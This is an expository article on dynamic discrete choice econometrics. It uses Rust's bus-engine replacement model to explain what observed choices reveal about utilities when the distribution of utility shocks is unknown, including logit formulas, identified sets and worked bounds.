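# Dynamic choice utilities when the shock distribution is unknown

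## What does a dynamic choice model assume, and what does it recover?

A dynamic discrete choice model describes someone who repeatedly picks one option from a short list, where each pick changes the situation in which the next is made. Economists have built such models of retirement, fertility, occupational choice, patent renewal and machine replacement. From records of what people did, they infer the payoffs that would have made those actions the best available, then use those payoffs to forecast behaviour under conditions not yet observed, such as a later pension age. A related method in machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and trace them to the same mathematics.

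Recorded circumstances never explain every choice, so dynamic choice models include utility shocks, the part of each period's payoff that the decision-maker sees and the researcher does not. To infer payoffs from choices, the researcher has to assume something about the distribution of these shocks, and nearly always picks the type I extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, note that researchers often choose it because it reduces the computation. If the true distribution is different or unknown, only some conclusions about preferences and policies still hold.

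### Harold Zurcher's buses

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), a common example in the field, models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, for every bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or installed a rebuilt one. Replacement was expensive (on average $9,499 for the newer buses and $7,513 for the 1975 models), but an old engine costs more to run and is more likely to strand passengers. Zurcher supplied ten years of monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs, and Rust fitted the model to 104 of the buses.

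The observed state, x, is the mileage since the last engine replacement, which Rust sorted into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. The action, d, is 0 for keeping the engine and 1 for replacing it. Flow utility is the part of the month's payoff that depends only on the action and the observed state. Keeping an engine yields u₀(x) = −c(x), where c(x) is the month's expected operating cost, including goodwill lost to breakdowns. Replacing it yields u₁(x) = −RC − c(0), because Zurcher pays the replacement cost RC and then runs an engine with no miles on it. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one mileage bin to another each month. For the 1975 buses, Rust estimated that a kept engine stays in its bin for another month with probability 0.39, moves up one bin with probability 0.60 and moves up two with probability 0.01. Replacement resets the mileage to zero. The discount factor β, which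 Rust set at 0.9999, is the weight on next month's payoffs relative to this month's.

A new engine lowers costs for years, so a sensible decision has to look ahead. Bellman's equation, the standard tool for such problems, does this one month at a time. The value of being at mileage x is the larger of two sums, one for each action, and each sum adds this month's flow utility to the discounted value that Zurcher can expect from next month onwards. In symbols,

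V(x) = max over d of { u_d(x) + β E[V(x′) | x, d] },

where x′ is next month's mileage and E[· | x, d] averages over it with the transition probabilities. The term with β in it is the continuation value, the expected discounted value of everything after the current period. V stands on both sides, but for β below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, and a computer can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side over and over.

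### Why the model needs shocks

The solution for the buses is to keep the engine below a single cutoff mileage and replace it above that. More generally, as Rawat and Rust explain, one action is strictly best in each state, except for exact ties, so someone who optimises has no reason to randomise.

Zurcher's records don't fit a mileage cutoff for replacing engines. Replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Part of that spread comes from combining different kinds of bus, but among the 1975 buses alone the range was still 121,300 to 387,300. Shum illustrates the problem in *Lecture notes* with two buses at 20,000 miles, only one of which gets a new engine. A model without shocks gives that outcome probability zero, whatever the costs are.

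One could solve the model first and afterwards tack a random error onto the predicted action. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, since the theory then has Zurcher optimising while the statistics have him straying from the optimum at random. Rust assumed instead that Zurcher knew things that the odometer did not show. A very low shock to keeping, ε₀, might be a component failure that brings the bus into the shop, and a high one might be a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly. A low shock to replacing, ε₁, might mean that every service bay is full or that no rebuilt engine is in stock. With the shocks included, the Bellman equation becomes

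V(x, ε) = max over d of { u_d(x) + ε_d + β E[V(x′, ε′) | x, d] }.

Zurcher still has one best action given everything he sees. A researcher who sees only the mileage can do no better than a probability.

### The maintained assumptions

That last equation makes strong assumptions, most of which *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) uses to define "Rust's model". One is that shocks are additive, so a shock raises or lowers the payoff of an action without changing the cost of another 5,000 miles. This may do little harm in a bus garage. In the paper's retirement example, however, it rules out unobserved differences in how much people value extra consumption, which may distort the estimate of their risk aversion.

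Norets and Tang consider conditional independence perhaps the model's strongest assumption. It requires that next month's mileage depend on this month's mileage and action but not on this month's shocks, and that next month's shocks not depend on this month's shocks once the new mileage is given. The expected value E[V(x′, ε′) | x, d] therefore does not condition on ε, which keeps the problem small enough to solve. A bus with a chronic fault that Zurcher knows about would violate the assumption, because the same bad shock would recur every month.

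Rust tested conditional independence by adding last month's decision to the formula for this month's choice. If shocks do not carry over, that decision should have no influence once the mileage is known. The test found no strong evidence against the assumption for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but it did for the newer buses (p = 0.004) and for all the buses together (p < 0.00001). Rust suspected that lasting differences between individual buses caused the rejections. The test also assumed a straight-line cost curve and extreme-value shocks, so an error in either assumption could have contributed.

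A further assumption is that the shocks are independent of the observed state, so their distribution is the same at 10,000 miles as at 300,000. This is debatable for engines, since old ones probably behave less predictably. Norets and Tang still adopt it because they consider the conclusions possible without it too weak for empirical work when the distribution is unknown. The researcher also assumes that Zurcher's expectations about mileage match the true transition probabilities.

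Under these assumptions the choice probabilities take a simple form. Write v_d(x) for the flow utility of action d plus its continuation value, that is, everything except the current shock. Zurcher replaces the engine when v₁(x) + ε₁ is at least v₀(x) + ε₀, so only the difference between the two shocks matters. If F is the probability distribution of ε₀ − ε₁, then

p(x) = F(v₁(x) − v₀(x)).

p(x) is a conditional choice probability, the probability of taking an action in a given observed state. Here it is the probability that, in a given month, Zurcher replaces an engine with x miles on it. With extreme-value shocks, F is the logistic curve and p(x) follows the logit formula. From here on, "the shock distribution" means F.

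### What it means to recover something

The bus records directly give the conditional choice probabilities and the transition probabilities, and everything else must be inferred. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, call two versions of a model observationally equivalent if they imply the same choice probabilities, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, distinguishes identification, which concerns what one could learn from unlimited data, from the error that comes with a finite sample. Few of the Madison buses went beyond 300,000 miles without a new engine, so Rust's estimates of the replacement probability at those mileages are imprecise, which is a sampling problem that data on more buses would fix.

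A quantity is point identified if only one value of it is compatible with the model and unlimited data. The monthly probability of replacing a 200,000-mile engine is an example. Otherwise, we can only narrow the quantity down to its identified set, which contains all the compatible values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all replacement costs from $7,000 to $12,000, and no others, could produce Zurcher's behaviour when paired with a suitable curve of operating costs. That interval is then the identified set for the replacement cost, RC. Its endpoints are sharp bounds, meaning that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions or data. Bounds of $5,000 and $20,000 would be correct but not sharp. Molinari calls a wider set like this an outer region and points out that it is often easier to compute and sometimes good enough, for instance to establish that a policy does no harm.

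A counterfactual is a prediction of behaviour or welfare under a change that has not been observed, such as the number of engines Zurcher would replace each year if engines cost twice as much. Rust used the model to draw the demand curve for engines, because engine prices had hardly changed in the past and the records gave no direct evidence of how demand would respond. He drew it once with β at 0.9999 and once with β at 0, which describes a Zurcher who ignores the future. The curves met at the actual price, but the short-sighted Zurcher replaced more engines than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices.

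### Ninety equations for 180 utilities

If the researcher knows both F and β, the observed probabilities give the value gap between replacing and keeping, δ(x) = v₁(x) − v₀(x), at every mileage, because δ(x) is the point at which F reaches p(x). With K observed states, there are K value gaps but 2K flow utilities, one for each action in each state. For the buses, this gives 90 equations and 180 unknowns.

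Norets and Tang arrange the equations so that one can see what the data do determine. Let U₁(x) be the expected discounted flow utility of replacing the engine every month for ever, starting from mileage x, and let U₀(x) be the same total for never replacing it. The value v₁(x) is U₁(x) plus a term W₁(x), the worth of being free to choose "keep" in later months whenever the shocks favour it. Likewise v₀(x) is U₀(x) plus W₀(x), the worth of being free to replace. Subtracting one from the other gives

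U₁(x) − U₀(x) = δ(x) − W₁(x) + W₀(x).

The researcher can compute the right-hand side. In each month, the freedom to keep is worth on average E[max(0, η − δ(x))], where η = ε₀ − ε₁ is a draw from F, and the freedom to replace is worth E[max(0, δ(x) − η)]. W₁ and W₀ add up these amounts over future months using the transition probabilities and β. So unlimited data determine only how two extreme policies compare at each mileage. If β is 0, the left-hand side equals u₁(x) − u₀(x), the difference in flow utility. If β is positive, as Magnac and Thesmar stress, the data do not determine even that difference.

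Different flow utilities can produce the same behaviour. Suppose we choose any number h(x) for each mileage x. For each action Zurcher can take at x, we add h(x) to his flow utility and subtract β times the value of h he can expect next month given that action. After discounting, the h added each month cancels, in expectation, the amount subtracted the month before. His expected discounted utility therefore rises by h at his starting mileage, whatever he does, so his choices stay the same even though every flow utility may have changed. The K values of h can be chosen freely, and K is exactly the number of missing equations.

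The missing restrictions have to come from outside the data. In Rust's set-up, a replacement has the same flow utility at all 90 mileages, which removes 89 unknowns, and the convention c(0) = 0 removes one more. That leaves RC and 89 operating costs, which 90 equations determine. If costs rise linearly with mileage, only RC and the slope remain, and the equations outnumber the unknowns. The unit of measurement is still arbitrary, since doubling every utility and every shock changes no choice. Rust normalized the scale by setting the variance of each shock to π²/6, and then estimated the replacement cost for the newer buses at 11.7 units. The actual cost was $9,499, so a unit is worth about $810. On this scale, Rust estimated that monthly operating costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles.

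To get rid of half the unknowns, a researcher might set the utility of keeping to zero at every mileage. Norets and Tang prove that this convention doesn't affect predictions about a change that adds known amounts to the payoffs or rescales them all. But it generally distorts predictions about a change in the transition probabilities, such as new routes on which buses accumulate miles faster. The charges in the bookkeeping trick cancelled the payments only because they matched the old pattern of mileage, so they generally won't cancel under a new one.

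Choice data alone don't determine the discount factor β either. With a straight-line cost curve and all 104 buses, Rust found that a β of 0.9999 fitted the choices better than a β of 0 (log-likelihoods of −300.3 and −306.6). When the cost curve could take any shape, both values gave a log-likelihood of −261.6. Magnac and Thesmar prove more generally that for any discount factor, any shock distribution and any utilities for one reference action, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions reproduces the data.

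### Not knowing the shock distribution

Even a researcher who knows F has fewer equations than unknowns. Not knowing F is a separate problem, because the terms on the other side of the equation, δ, W₁ and W₀, all depend on it. Suppose that at some mileage Zurcher replaces one engine in a thousand each month. The preferences inferred from this behaviour depend on the shock distribution. If the shocks are extreme-value, replacing must be worth 6.9 units less than keeping. If they are normal with the same variance, the gap is 5.6 units.

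The restrictions that made up for the missing equations do not make up for not knowing F. With RC and 89 free operating costs, each candidate for F produces its own complete set of costs, which matches the choice probabilities exactly. If F is known, assuming a straight-line cost curve is more than enough to determine RC and the slope. If F is unknown, the same assumption rules out some candidates, but Norets and Tang show that the researcher still gets a set of possible utilities and a set of possible predictions.

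## What does the extreme-value assumption do in the calculation?

A researcher who infers Zurcher's costs from his records uses the shock distribution F in two calculations. The first converts the probability of replacing an engine into the difference in value between replacing and keeping it. The second finds how much it is worth to Zurcher to be able to decide next month, after he has seen that month's shocks. With extreme-value shocks, each calculation takes one short formula.

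### Converting probabilities and pricing options

The value gap δ(x) is the point at which F reaches p(x), in other words a quantile of F,

δ(x) = Q(p(x)),

where Q is the inverse of F. For small probabilities it is negative. Replacing is then the worse choice in an ordinary month, and Zurcher does it only when the shocks favour it strongly.

The option price is the monthly worth of being free to keep the engine, the amount that W₁ adds up over future months. Call it

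h(δ) = E[max(0, η − δ)],

the expected excess of the shock difference η over δ. In finance, the same expression gives the expected payoff of a call option with strike price δ. Write V̄(x) for the value that Zurcher can expect at mileage x before he sees the month's shocks. If he were bound to replace the engine that month he could expect v₁(x), because the shocks average zero, and the freedom to keep it adds h:

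V̄(x) = v₁(x) + h(δ(x)).

The freedom to replace is worth δ + h(δ).

h(δ) is a truncated mean of F, the integral of s dF(s) over all values s above δ, minus (1 − p)δ. Norets and Tang prove that F affects the choice probabilities only through its quantile and its truncated mean at each observed state. For the buses, that makes at most 180 numbers.

Valuing the option requires more of F than converting a probability does. In *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2018) write the truncated mean as an area under the quantile curve Q. Converting a probability uses the height of that curve at one point, while valuing the option uses the whole curve on one side of that point. The bus records give p at no more than 90 points.

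In a static model, today's choice has no later consequences, so only the conversion is needed, and the difference in flow utility, u₁(x) − u₀(x), is Q(p(x)). The same holds in Rust's model if β is 0, or if next month's mileage does not depend on this month's action, because the two continuation values are then equal and cancel. Replacing one F with another in a static model changes the sizes of the utility differences but not their order. Buchholz and colleagues point out that studies of static choice could therefore treat F as a nuisance and not estimate it. In a dynamic model, F also describes what the decision-maker expects from future shocks, so a mistake about F leads to a mistake about the continuation values.

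### The formulas for Gumbel shocks

A standard Gumbel shock falls below z with probability exp(−e^(−z)). Its variance is π²/6. Its mean is Euler's constant, γ ≈ 0.577, which Rust subtracts so that the shocks average zero. This leaves η unchanged because both shocks shift by the same amount.

The choice probability follows in a few steps, which Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, sets out in full. Fix the shock to replacing, ε₁. Replacing wins if ε₀ is below ε₁ + δ, which has probability exp(−e^(−ε₁−δ)). To average over ε₁, multiply by its density, e^(−ε₁) exp(−e^(−ε₁)), and integrate. The substitution t = e^(−ε₁) turns the integral into

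p = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−δ))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−δ)).

This is the logistic curve. Multiplying top and bottom by e^(v₁) gives the logit formula,

p = e^(v₁) / (e^(v₀) + e^(v₁)).

Solving for δ gives the conversion formula:

δ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

With Gumbel shocks, the value gap is the logarithm of the odds of replacing. If Zurcher replaces one engine in ten, the odds are 1 to 9 and the gap is ln(1/9), or −2.20 units. Economists name this step after Hotz and Miller, who proved in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993) that choice probabilities determine the value gaps for a broad class of shock distributions and any finite number of options. Inverting the probabilities does not require Gumbel shocks, but they reduce it to a simple formula.

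The price of the option comes from another property of Gumbel shocks, which is that the larger of two independent ones is again Gumbel. Zurcher's better option is worth less than z only if both options are. Multiplying the two probabilities gives exp(−e^(−z)(e^(v₀) + e^(v₁))), a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln(e^(v₀) + e^(v₁)). Since the shocks average zero,

V̄(x) = ln(e^(v₀(x)) + e^(v₁(x))).

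This is the log-sum formula. Its result is always greater than the larger of the two values. The difference is largest when the two are equal, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Subtracting v₁ leaves h(δ) = ln(1 + e^(−δ)) = −ln p. So the freedom to keep an engine is worth −ln p, and the freedom to replace it is worth −ln(1 − p). At a mileage where Zurcher replaces one engine in a thousand (p = 0.001), the freedom to keep is worth 6.9 units and the freedom to replace is worth 0.001.

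The conversion from choice probabilities to value differences and the value of having the option have to come from the same shock distribution. Rust shows that, for any shock distribution, the slope of V̄ with respect to v₁ is the probability of replacing. If someone paid Zurcher an extra penny for each replacement, he would gain a penny only in the months when he replaces, so his expected gain each month would be a penny times the probability of replacing. With extreme-value shocks, V̄ is the log-sum, and its derivative with respect to v₁ is the logit formula.

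### Why researchers adopted it

The main reason was computation. To find the costs that best fit the records, Rust had to solve the Bellman equation again for every trial set of costs. With extreme-value shocks, the equation becomes

V̄(x) = ln Σ_d exp(u_d(x) + β E[V̄(x′) | x, d]),

in which the shocks no longer appear, so there is nothing left to integrate over them. On an IBM PC of the 1980s, a program took about a minute to solve the 90 equations and four minutes to evaluate one trial set of costs on some 16,000 monthly observations. A numerical integral at every mileage and every step would have added to that. For two options the integral has only one dimension, which is little trouble for a modern computer, so this reason now carries less weight in models like the bus garage than in models with many options.

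Hotz and Miller used the formulas to avoid solving the Bellman equation. In their simplest example, a couple decides each period whether to be sterilised. Sterilisation is irreversible, so its value is the discounted utility of the children the couple already has. The value of reaching next period still fertile is then the value of sterilisation in that period plus −ln p, where p is the probability that a couple in that position chooses it. The researcher can estimate p from the records of similar couples. If p were 0.05, the freedom to go on waiting would be worth 3.0 units of utility. Their study applied the method to couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey, whose full birth histories would have made the usual method too computationally demanding. The method depends on −ln p being the right amount to add, so any error in the assumed distribution leads to errors in the continuation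 values.

Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, say that economic theory typically provides "little or no guidance" on the right shock distribution. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, list a known shock distribution among the field's standard assumptions and warn that assuming the wrong distribution affects counterfactuals.

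Two theoretical arguments favour the Gumbel distribution, but neither helps much with buses. The first is a statistical result that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent random draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. This might suit an option such as "drive to work", which can stand for the best of dozens of unrecorded routes. But there is no obvious reason why a missing spare part or a full service bay should be the largest of many draws.

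The other argument starts from a rule proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Heckman derives the logit formula from this rule and the requirement that every option has some chance of being chosen. The rule doesn't restrict Zurcher's behaviour, because he has only two options, but it does restrict choices among three or more, where it causes problems.

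The Gumbel distribution is also an odd choice for shocks in a garage, because its upper tail is long and its lower tail is extremely short. On Rust's scale, it implies a pleasant surprise of +3 units or more (about $2,400) once in 36 months, but a shock of −3 or less, such as a component failure, only once in 79,000 months. With two options this asymmetry doesn't matter, because only the difference between the shocks affects choices. If both shocks had the opposite shape, with long lower tails, their difference would have exactly the same logistic distribution.

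Larsen, Oswald and colleagues (2012), in *A test of the extreme value type I assumption*, could not reject extreme-value shocks in most versions of the bus model. This is weak support for the assumption, because it is hard to rule out models with the bus data. Rust tried cubic, linear, square-root and hyperbolic cost curves on up to 8,156 monthly observations, and a statistical test could not reject any of them. Moreover, any shock distribution F fits perfectly if operating costs can take any value at each mileage, so a test of F must also assume something about costs.

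### Where the distributions disagree

The normal distribution is the obvious alternative to the logistic. The table gives the value gaps implied by three replacement probabilities under the logistic F and under a normal distribution with the same variance, π²/3 (a standard deviation of 1.81).

| Monthly probability of replacing | Value gap if F is logistic | Value gap if F is normal |
|---|---|---|
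| 0.1 | −2.20 | −2.32 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.22 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | −6.75 |

The choice between the logistic and normal distributions hardly matters for moderate probabilities, and at p = 0.04 both give a utility gap of −3.18. The gaps differ for rare events because the logistic distribution has fatter tails. Each tenfold fall in a small probability adds about 2.3 units to the size of the logistic gap, but progressively less to the normal one. At one replacement in 10,000, the two gaps differ by 2.5 units, or about $2,000 at $810 a unit.

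Changing the units of utility would not remove the disagreement, because it multiplies every gap in a column by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. The gap at 0.0001 is 4.2 times the gap at 0.1 under the logistic distribution, but 2.9 times under the normal.

Data in this field often involve rare choices. No Madison bus got a new engine before 82,400 miles, so the observed replacement frequency is zero in the first 16 mileage bins. The log odds there are minus infinity, and the value gap can't be computed without using data from other mileages. Hotz and Miller recommend smoothing across similar states when some have few or no observations. In Rust's model, an assumed cost curve links the mileages instead, and the tail of F then determines the choice probabilities implied by the values on that curve. Christensen and Connault similarly note that forecasting choices under a new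 policy often requires probabilities of tail events that the data do not contain.

### A two-state example

A smaller example shows both uses of F. A machine is in either a low or a high state of wear. Keeping it costs nothing in the low state and c in the high state, and leads to the high state next period. Replacing it costs R in either state and leads to the low state next period. The discount factor is 0.9. The owner replaces the machine with probability 0.1 in the low state and 0.5 in the high state. If F is known, these two probabilities determine c and R.

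The values of the actions, leaving out current shocks, are

v₀(low) = 0.9 V̄(high),

v₀(high) = −c + 0.9 V̄(high),

v₁(low) = v₁(high) = −R + 0.9 V̄(low).

Replacing has the same value in both states, while keeping is worse by c in the high state. The value gap between replacing and keeping is therefore larger by c in the high state, so for any F

c = Q(0.5) − Q(0.1).

To find R, use V̄ = v₁ + h(δ). Since v₁ is the same in both states, it drops out of the difference:

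V̄(low) − V̄(high) = h(δ(low)) − h(δ(high)).

In the low state, the value gap is δ(low) = −R + 0.9[V̄(low) − V̄(high)]. Substituting and rearranging gives, again for any F,

R = 0.9[h(δ(low)) − h(δ(high))] − δ(low).

Under logit, the value gaps are ln(1/9) = −2.197 in the low state and ln 1 = 0 in the high state, so c = 2.197. The option values are −ln 0.1 = 2.303 and −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Their difference, multiplied by β = 0.9, is 1.448, so R = 1.448 + 2.197 = 3.646 after rounding. About 40 per cent of the inferred replacement cost therefore comes from the option values. If β were 0, R would equal c.

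Solving the model forwards with these costs confirms the answer. V̄ is −13.43 in the low state and −15.04 in the high state. In the low state, keeping is worth 0.9 × (−15.04) = −13.54 and replacing is worth −3.65 + 0.9 × (−13.43) = −15.73. The log-sum of these values is −13.43, which matches V̄ in the low state. Replacing is worth 2.20 less than keeping, which gives a replacement probability of 0.1. In the high state both actions are worth −15.73, so the owner replaces half the time.

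If F is normal with the same variance, the same behaviour implies c = 2.32 and R = 3.84, each 5 or 6 per cent higher than under logit. The differences are small because the two distributions nearly agree at replacement probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. If the owner instead replaced only one low-wear machine in 10,000, R would be 16.9 under logit and 12.2 under the normal distribution. The value gaps in the low state differ by only 2.5 units, but the estimates of R differ by 4.7, because the tail of F affects the option value as well as the conversion of choice probabilities into value gaps.

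## What do choices reveal about utilities when the shock distribution is unknown?

The normal distribution is only one alternative to the logistic, and trying a few more would not show how much the inferred costs could change. Norets and Tang instead allow any shock distribution F with a mean of zero and a positive density everywhere. They keep the rest of Rust's model, including the assumption that the shocks do not depend on mileage. For two options and a finite number of observed states, they work out exactly which utilities could have produced the observed choices.

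### From a curve to a list of numbers

An unknown F is an unknown curve, and no computer can search through all curves. It doesn't have to, because only two numbers matter at each mileage, the value gap δ(x) and the truncated mean above it. Write the truncated mean as

e(x) = ∫ s dF(s), taken over all s above δ(x).

Despite its name, e(x) is a total, not an average. Dividing it by 1 − p(x), the probability that the shock difference exceeds δ(x), gives the average shock difference above δ(x). The freedom to keep an engine for a month is worth e − (1 − p)δ, and the freedom to replace it is worth e + pδ. The researcher already knows p, the transition probabilities and β, so the equation that compares replacing every month with never replacing is linear in its unknowns, which are the flow utilities, the δs and the es.

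Not every list of δs and es belongs to a genuine probability distribution. Norets and Tang give the exact test. Number the distinct choice probabilities from largest to smallest, p₁ > p₂ > … > p_L, and number the δs and es to match. A suitable F exists if and only if

e₁/(1 − p₁) > δ₁ > (e₂ − e₁)/(p₁ − p₂) > δ₂ > … > δ_L > −e_L/p_L.

States with the same choice probability must share the same δ and the same e.

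The chain has a simple geometric meaning. The δs cut the line of possible shock differences into intervals. A draw from F falls between δ₂ and δ₁ with probability p₁ − p₂, and that interval contributes e₂ − e₁ to the overall mean. The average draw within the interval is therefore (e₂ − e₁)/(p₁ − p₂), which must lie between δ₂ and δ₁. Similarly, draws above δ₁ average e₁/(1 − p₁), which must exceed δ₁. Because the whole distribution averages zero, draws below δ_L contribute −e_L to the mean, so their average is −e_L/p_L, which must be less than δ_L.

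So any real F passes the test. The theorem also says that any list that passes comes from some distribution, which is less obvious. Norets and Tang prove this by building one. They use exponential tails above δ₁ and below δ_L, scaled to give the required averages. They split each interval in between at its required average and make the density flat on either side, with more probability on the shorter side. For example, suppose the interval from −3 to 0 must have probability 0.4 and average −1. Then a third of that probability is spread evenly between −3 and −1, and two-thirds between −1 and 0. The two parts average −2 and −0.5, so their weighted average is −1.

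Such a staircase is not a realistic description of a bus garage, but it only has to exist, and smoother curves work too. Norets and Shimizu (2022), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that when the number of observed states is finite, a finite mixture of Gumbel distributions can exactly reproduce the choice probabilities that any well-behaved F generates, with the utilities unchanged. An exact match for the bus model takes 182 components, but they find that a small number gives a good approximation in practice.

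The theorem also shows why the data cannot determine the utilities uniquely. With straight-line operating costs, the bus data give 90 equations in 183 unknowns: 90 δs, 90 es, the median of F (needed to fix the unit) and two cost parameters. The inequalities are strict, so if one solution of the equations satisfies them, all solutions close enough to it do too. More generally, Buchholz and colleagues state that point identification is impossible if the observed states are discrete and the shocks are continuous.

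Comparing δ across mileages relies on F being the same at every mileage. If each mileage had its own F, every state would have a separate chain of inequalities, e/(1 − p) > δ > −e/p, and nothing would connect the δ of one state to that of another. Zurcher's greater readiness to replace old engines could then come from a change in the shock distribution, so we could not infer from it that old engines cost more to run.

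### The unit of utility

The unit of utility is arbitrary, as it is when F is known. Rust set it by fixing the variance of the shocks. Norets and Tang instead set the truncated mean above the median of F to ln 2, about 0.693, which is its value for the standard logistic distribution, so logit estimates keep their usual scale.

This choice keeps the problem linear, because the truncated mean above the median is one more e in the chain, whereas the variance depends on the whole of F and may not be finite. It also implies that the median lies between −1.39 and 1.39. Half the probability lies above the median and contributes ln 2, so the draws there average 2 ln 2, or 1.39, and the draws below average −1.39.

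The normalization is harmless only if the permitted utilities can be rescaled freely. A linear cost function with an unknown slope allows this, but a rule that a new engine costs exactly ten units would not, because it already fixes the scale.

### Tracing the identified set

The identified set contains every combination of flow utilities for which some δs and es satisfy the equations, the chain of inequalities and the normalization. Researchers can shrink this set with shape restrictions, such as requiring operating costs to rise with mileage, or to rise linearly with it.

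If the restrictions on utility define a convex set, so that any weighted average of two permitted utilities is also permitted, the identified set is convex as well. Suppose one set of costs fits the data with one shock distribution, and a second set of costs fits with another. The conditions are linear, so averaging the costs, the δs and the es of the two solutions gives a third solution. The F in the third solution has a quantile function halfway between the other two, which is not the same as a 50-50 mixture of the two distributions. In practice, convexity means we only need to find the boundary of the identified set, because the set has no holes or separate pieces.

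Linear programming, the standard method for maximizing a linear expression subject to linear constraints, finds the edge of the set. With two cost parameters, it finds the lowest and highest values that a point of the set can reach in a given direction in the plane. These values give two parallel lines that touch the set on opposite sides, and repeating this for many directions encloses the set. Another method covers the plane with small rectangles, starts from one that contains a solution, and tests its eight neighbours, then theirs, until it has traced the whole edge. Norets and Tang found this second method numerically more stable for the buses. Each linear program took about one second on an ordinary PC.

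In the working-paper version, Norets and Tang apply the same tools to a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The 30 states combine five market sizes, three levels of competition and whether the firm was in the market last period. The three unknown utility parameters are one for variable profits, a fixed cost and an entry cost. Norets and Tang estimate the choice probabilities from 30,000 simulated decisions, once as plain frequencies and once requiring that some F and some values of the three parameters could generate them. The requirement narrows the estimates considerably. So a model with an unknown F still limits which choice probabilities are possible, provided that the utilities obey some restriction. In the bus model, for instance, if costs rise linearly with mileage, the probability of replacement rises with each successive mileage bin, whatever F is.

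### Bounds for the two-state machine

The machine with two states of wear is small enough to solve by hand. Its owner replaces it with probability 0.1 in the low state and 0.5 in the high state. The probability of 0.5 makes δ(high) the median of F, so the normalization gives e(high) = ln 2 and the chain becomes

2 ln 2 > δ(high) > [e(low) − ln 2]/0.4 > δ(low) > −10 e(low).

The running cost c = δ(high) − δ(low) must be positive but can be arbitrarily small. Its upper bound comes from taking each inequality to its limit. As δ(high) approaches 2 ln 2, e(low) can approach 1.8 ln 2, and δ(low) can then approach −18 ln 2. So c can be anything between 0 and 20 ln 2, or 13.86 units, compared with 2.20 under logit.

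One kind of shock distribution accounts for both extremes. Suppose nine draws in ten fall close to +1.39, which favours keeping the machine, and the tenth falls near −12.48, which strongly favours replacing it. There is almost no probability between the two clusters, so F is nearly flat there at a height of 0.1. If an owner replaces one low-wear machine in ten, the value gap could therefore be anywhere between the clusters. If the gap is close to −12.48, wear must be very expensive to raise the probability of replacement to a half. If it is just below the cluster around 1.39, a tiny extra cost is enough, because it moves the gap into the middle of that cluster.

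For the replacement cost, recall that R = 0.9[h(δ(low)) − h(δ(high))] − δ(low), where h is the option price. Raising δ by a small amount lowers h by that amount times 1 − F(δ), the probability that the option pays. Between the two value gaps F lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so h falls by something between 0.5c and 0.9c. Multiplying by 0.9 and replacing −δ(low) with c − δ(high) gives

1.45c − δ(high) < R < 1.81c − δ(high).

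The median δ(high) can lie anywhere between −1.39 and 1.39. If c is close to zero, R is close to −δ(high) and may well be negative. An owner with negative R would receive a small subsidy for every replacement and still usually keep the machine, because the typical shock favours keeping it. So without an assumption about F, these choices don't show whether replacement is a cost. R can also reach 23.7. The identified set for (c, R) is a quadrilateral with corners at (0, −1.39), (0, 1.39), (2.77, 2.63) and (13.86, 23.71). The logit point (2.20, 3.65) lies inside it, well towards the lower end.

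#### A zero median

The trouble with the sign of R comes from the median, and there is a good case for setting the median to zero. If the two shocks are independent draws from the same distribution, their difference is symmetric, whatever that distribution is, and a symmetric distribution with mean zero has median zero. With δ(high) = 0, the inequality above becomes

1.45 < R/c < 1.81.

The ratio is 1.66 with logit shocks and 1.65 with normal shocks. Requiring all of F to be symmetric, rather than restricting only its median, would not tighten anything here because neither choice probability is above one half.

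This result is much more useful than the separate bounds on c and R. Suppose the owner's accounts show that a replacement costs $10,000. Then running a worn machine costs between about $5,500 and $6,900 more per period than running a fresh one. The logit estimate is about $6,030. Both costs remain very uncertain relative to the shocks, since c can still be anything from 0 to 10 ln 2, or about 6.93. But a researcher who knows one cost in dollars may not need to know how large the costs are relative to the shocks.

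#### Quantile bands

A researcher can choose from a range of assumptions between a logistic distribution and an unrestricted one. Norets and Tang require each δ to stay within a band around the corresponding logistic quantile. The half-width of the band is a multiplier, bd, times either the standard deviation of the logistic distribution (1.81) or the distance between the logistic and normal quantiles, whichever is larger. These constraints are linear in the δs, so they can be added directly to the linear programs. Norets and Tang used multipliers of 1 and 0.25. At the probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, the standard deviation is larger, so these multipliers give half-widths of 1.81 and 0.45.

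| Assumption about F | Running cost c | Replacement cost R |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond mean zero | 0 to 13.86 | −1.39 to 23.71 |
| Median zero | 0 to 6.93 | 0 to 12.55 |
| Band with multiplier 1 | 0 to 5.40 | 0.38 to 8.38 |
| Band with multiplier 0.25 | 1.29 to 3.10 | 2.49 to 5.17 |
| Logistic | 2.20 | 3.65 |

The wider band is enough to ensure that R is positive, but only the narrower band gives a useful lower bound on c. Even with the narrower band, the highest permitted value of c is more than twice the lowest, although every value gap is within half a unit of its logistic value. Researchers can show how much a conclusion depends on the logistic shape by reporting results for several multipliers, but the multiplier has no natural value and the data cannot determine one.

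### Why rare choices make the bounds wide

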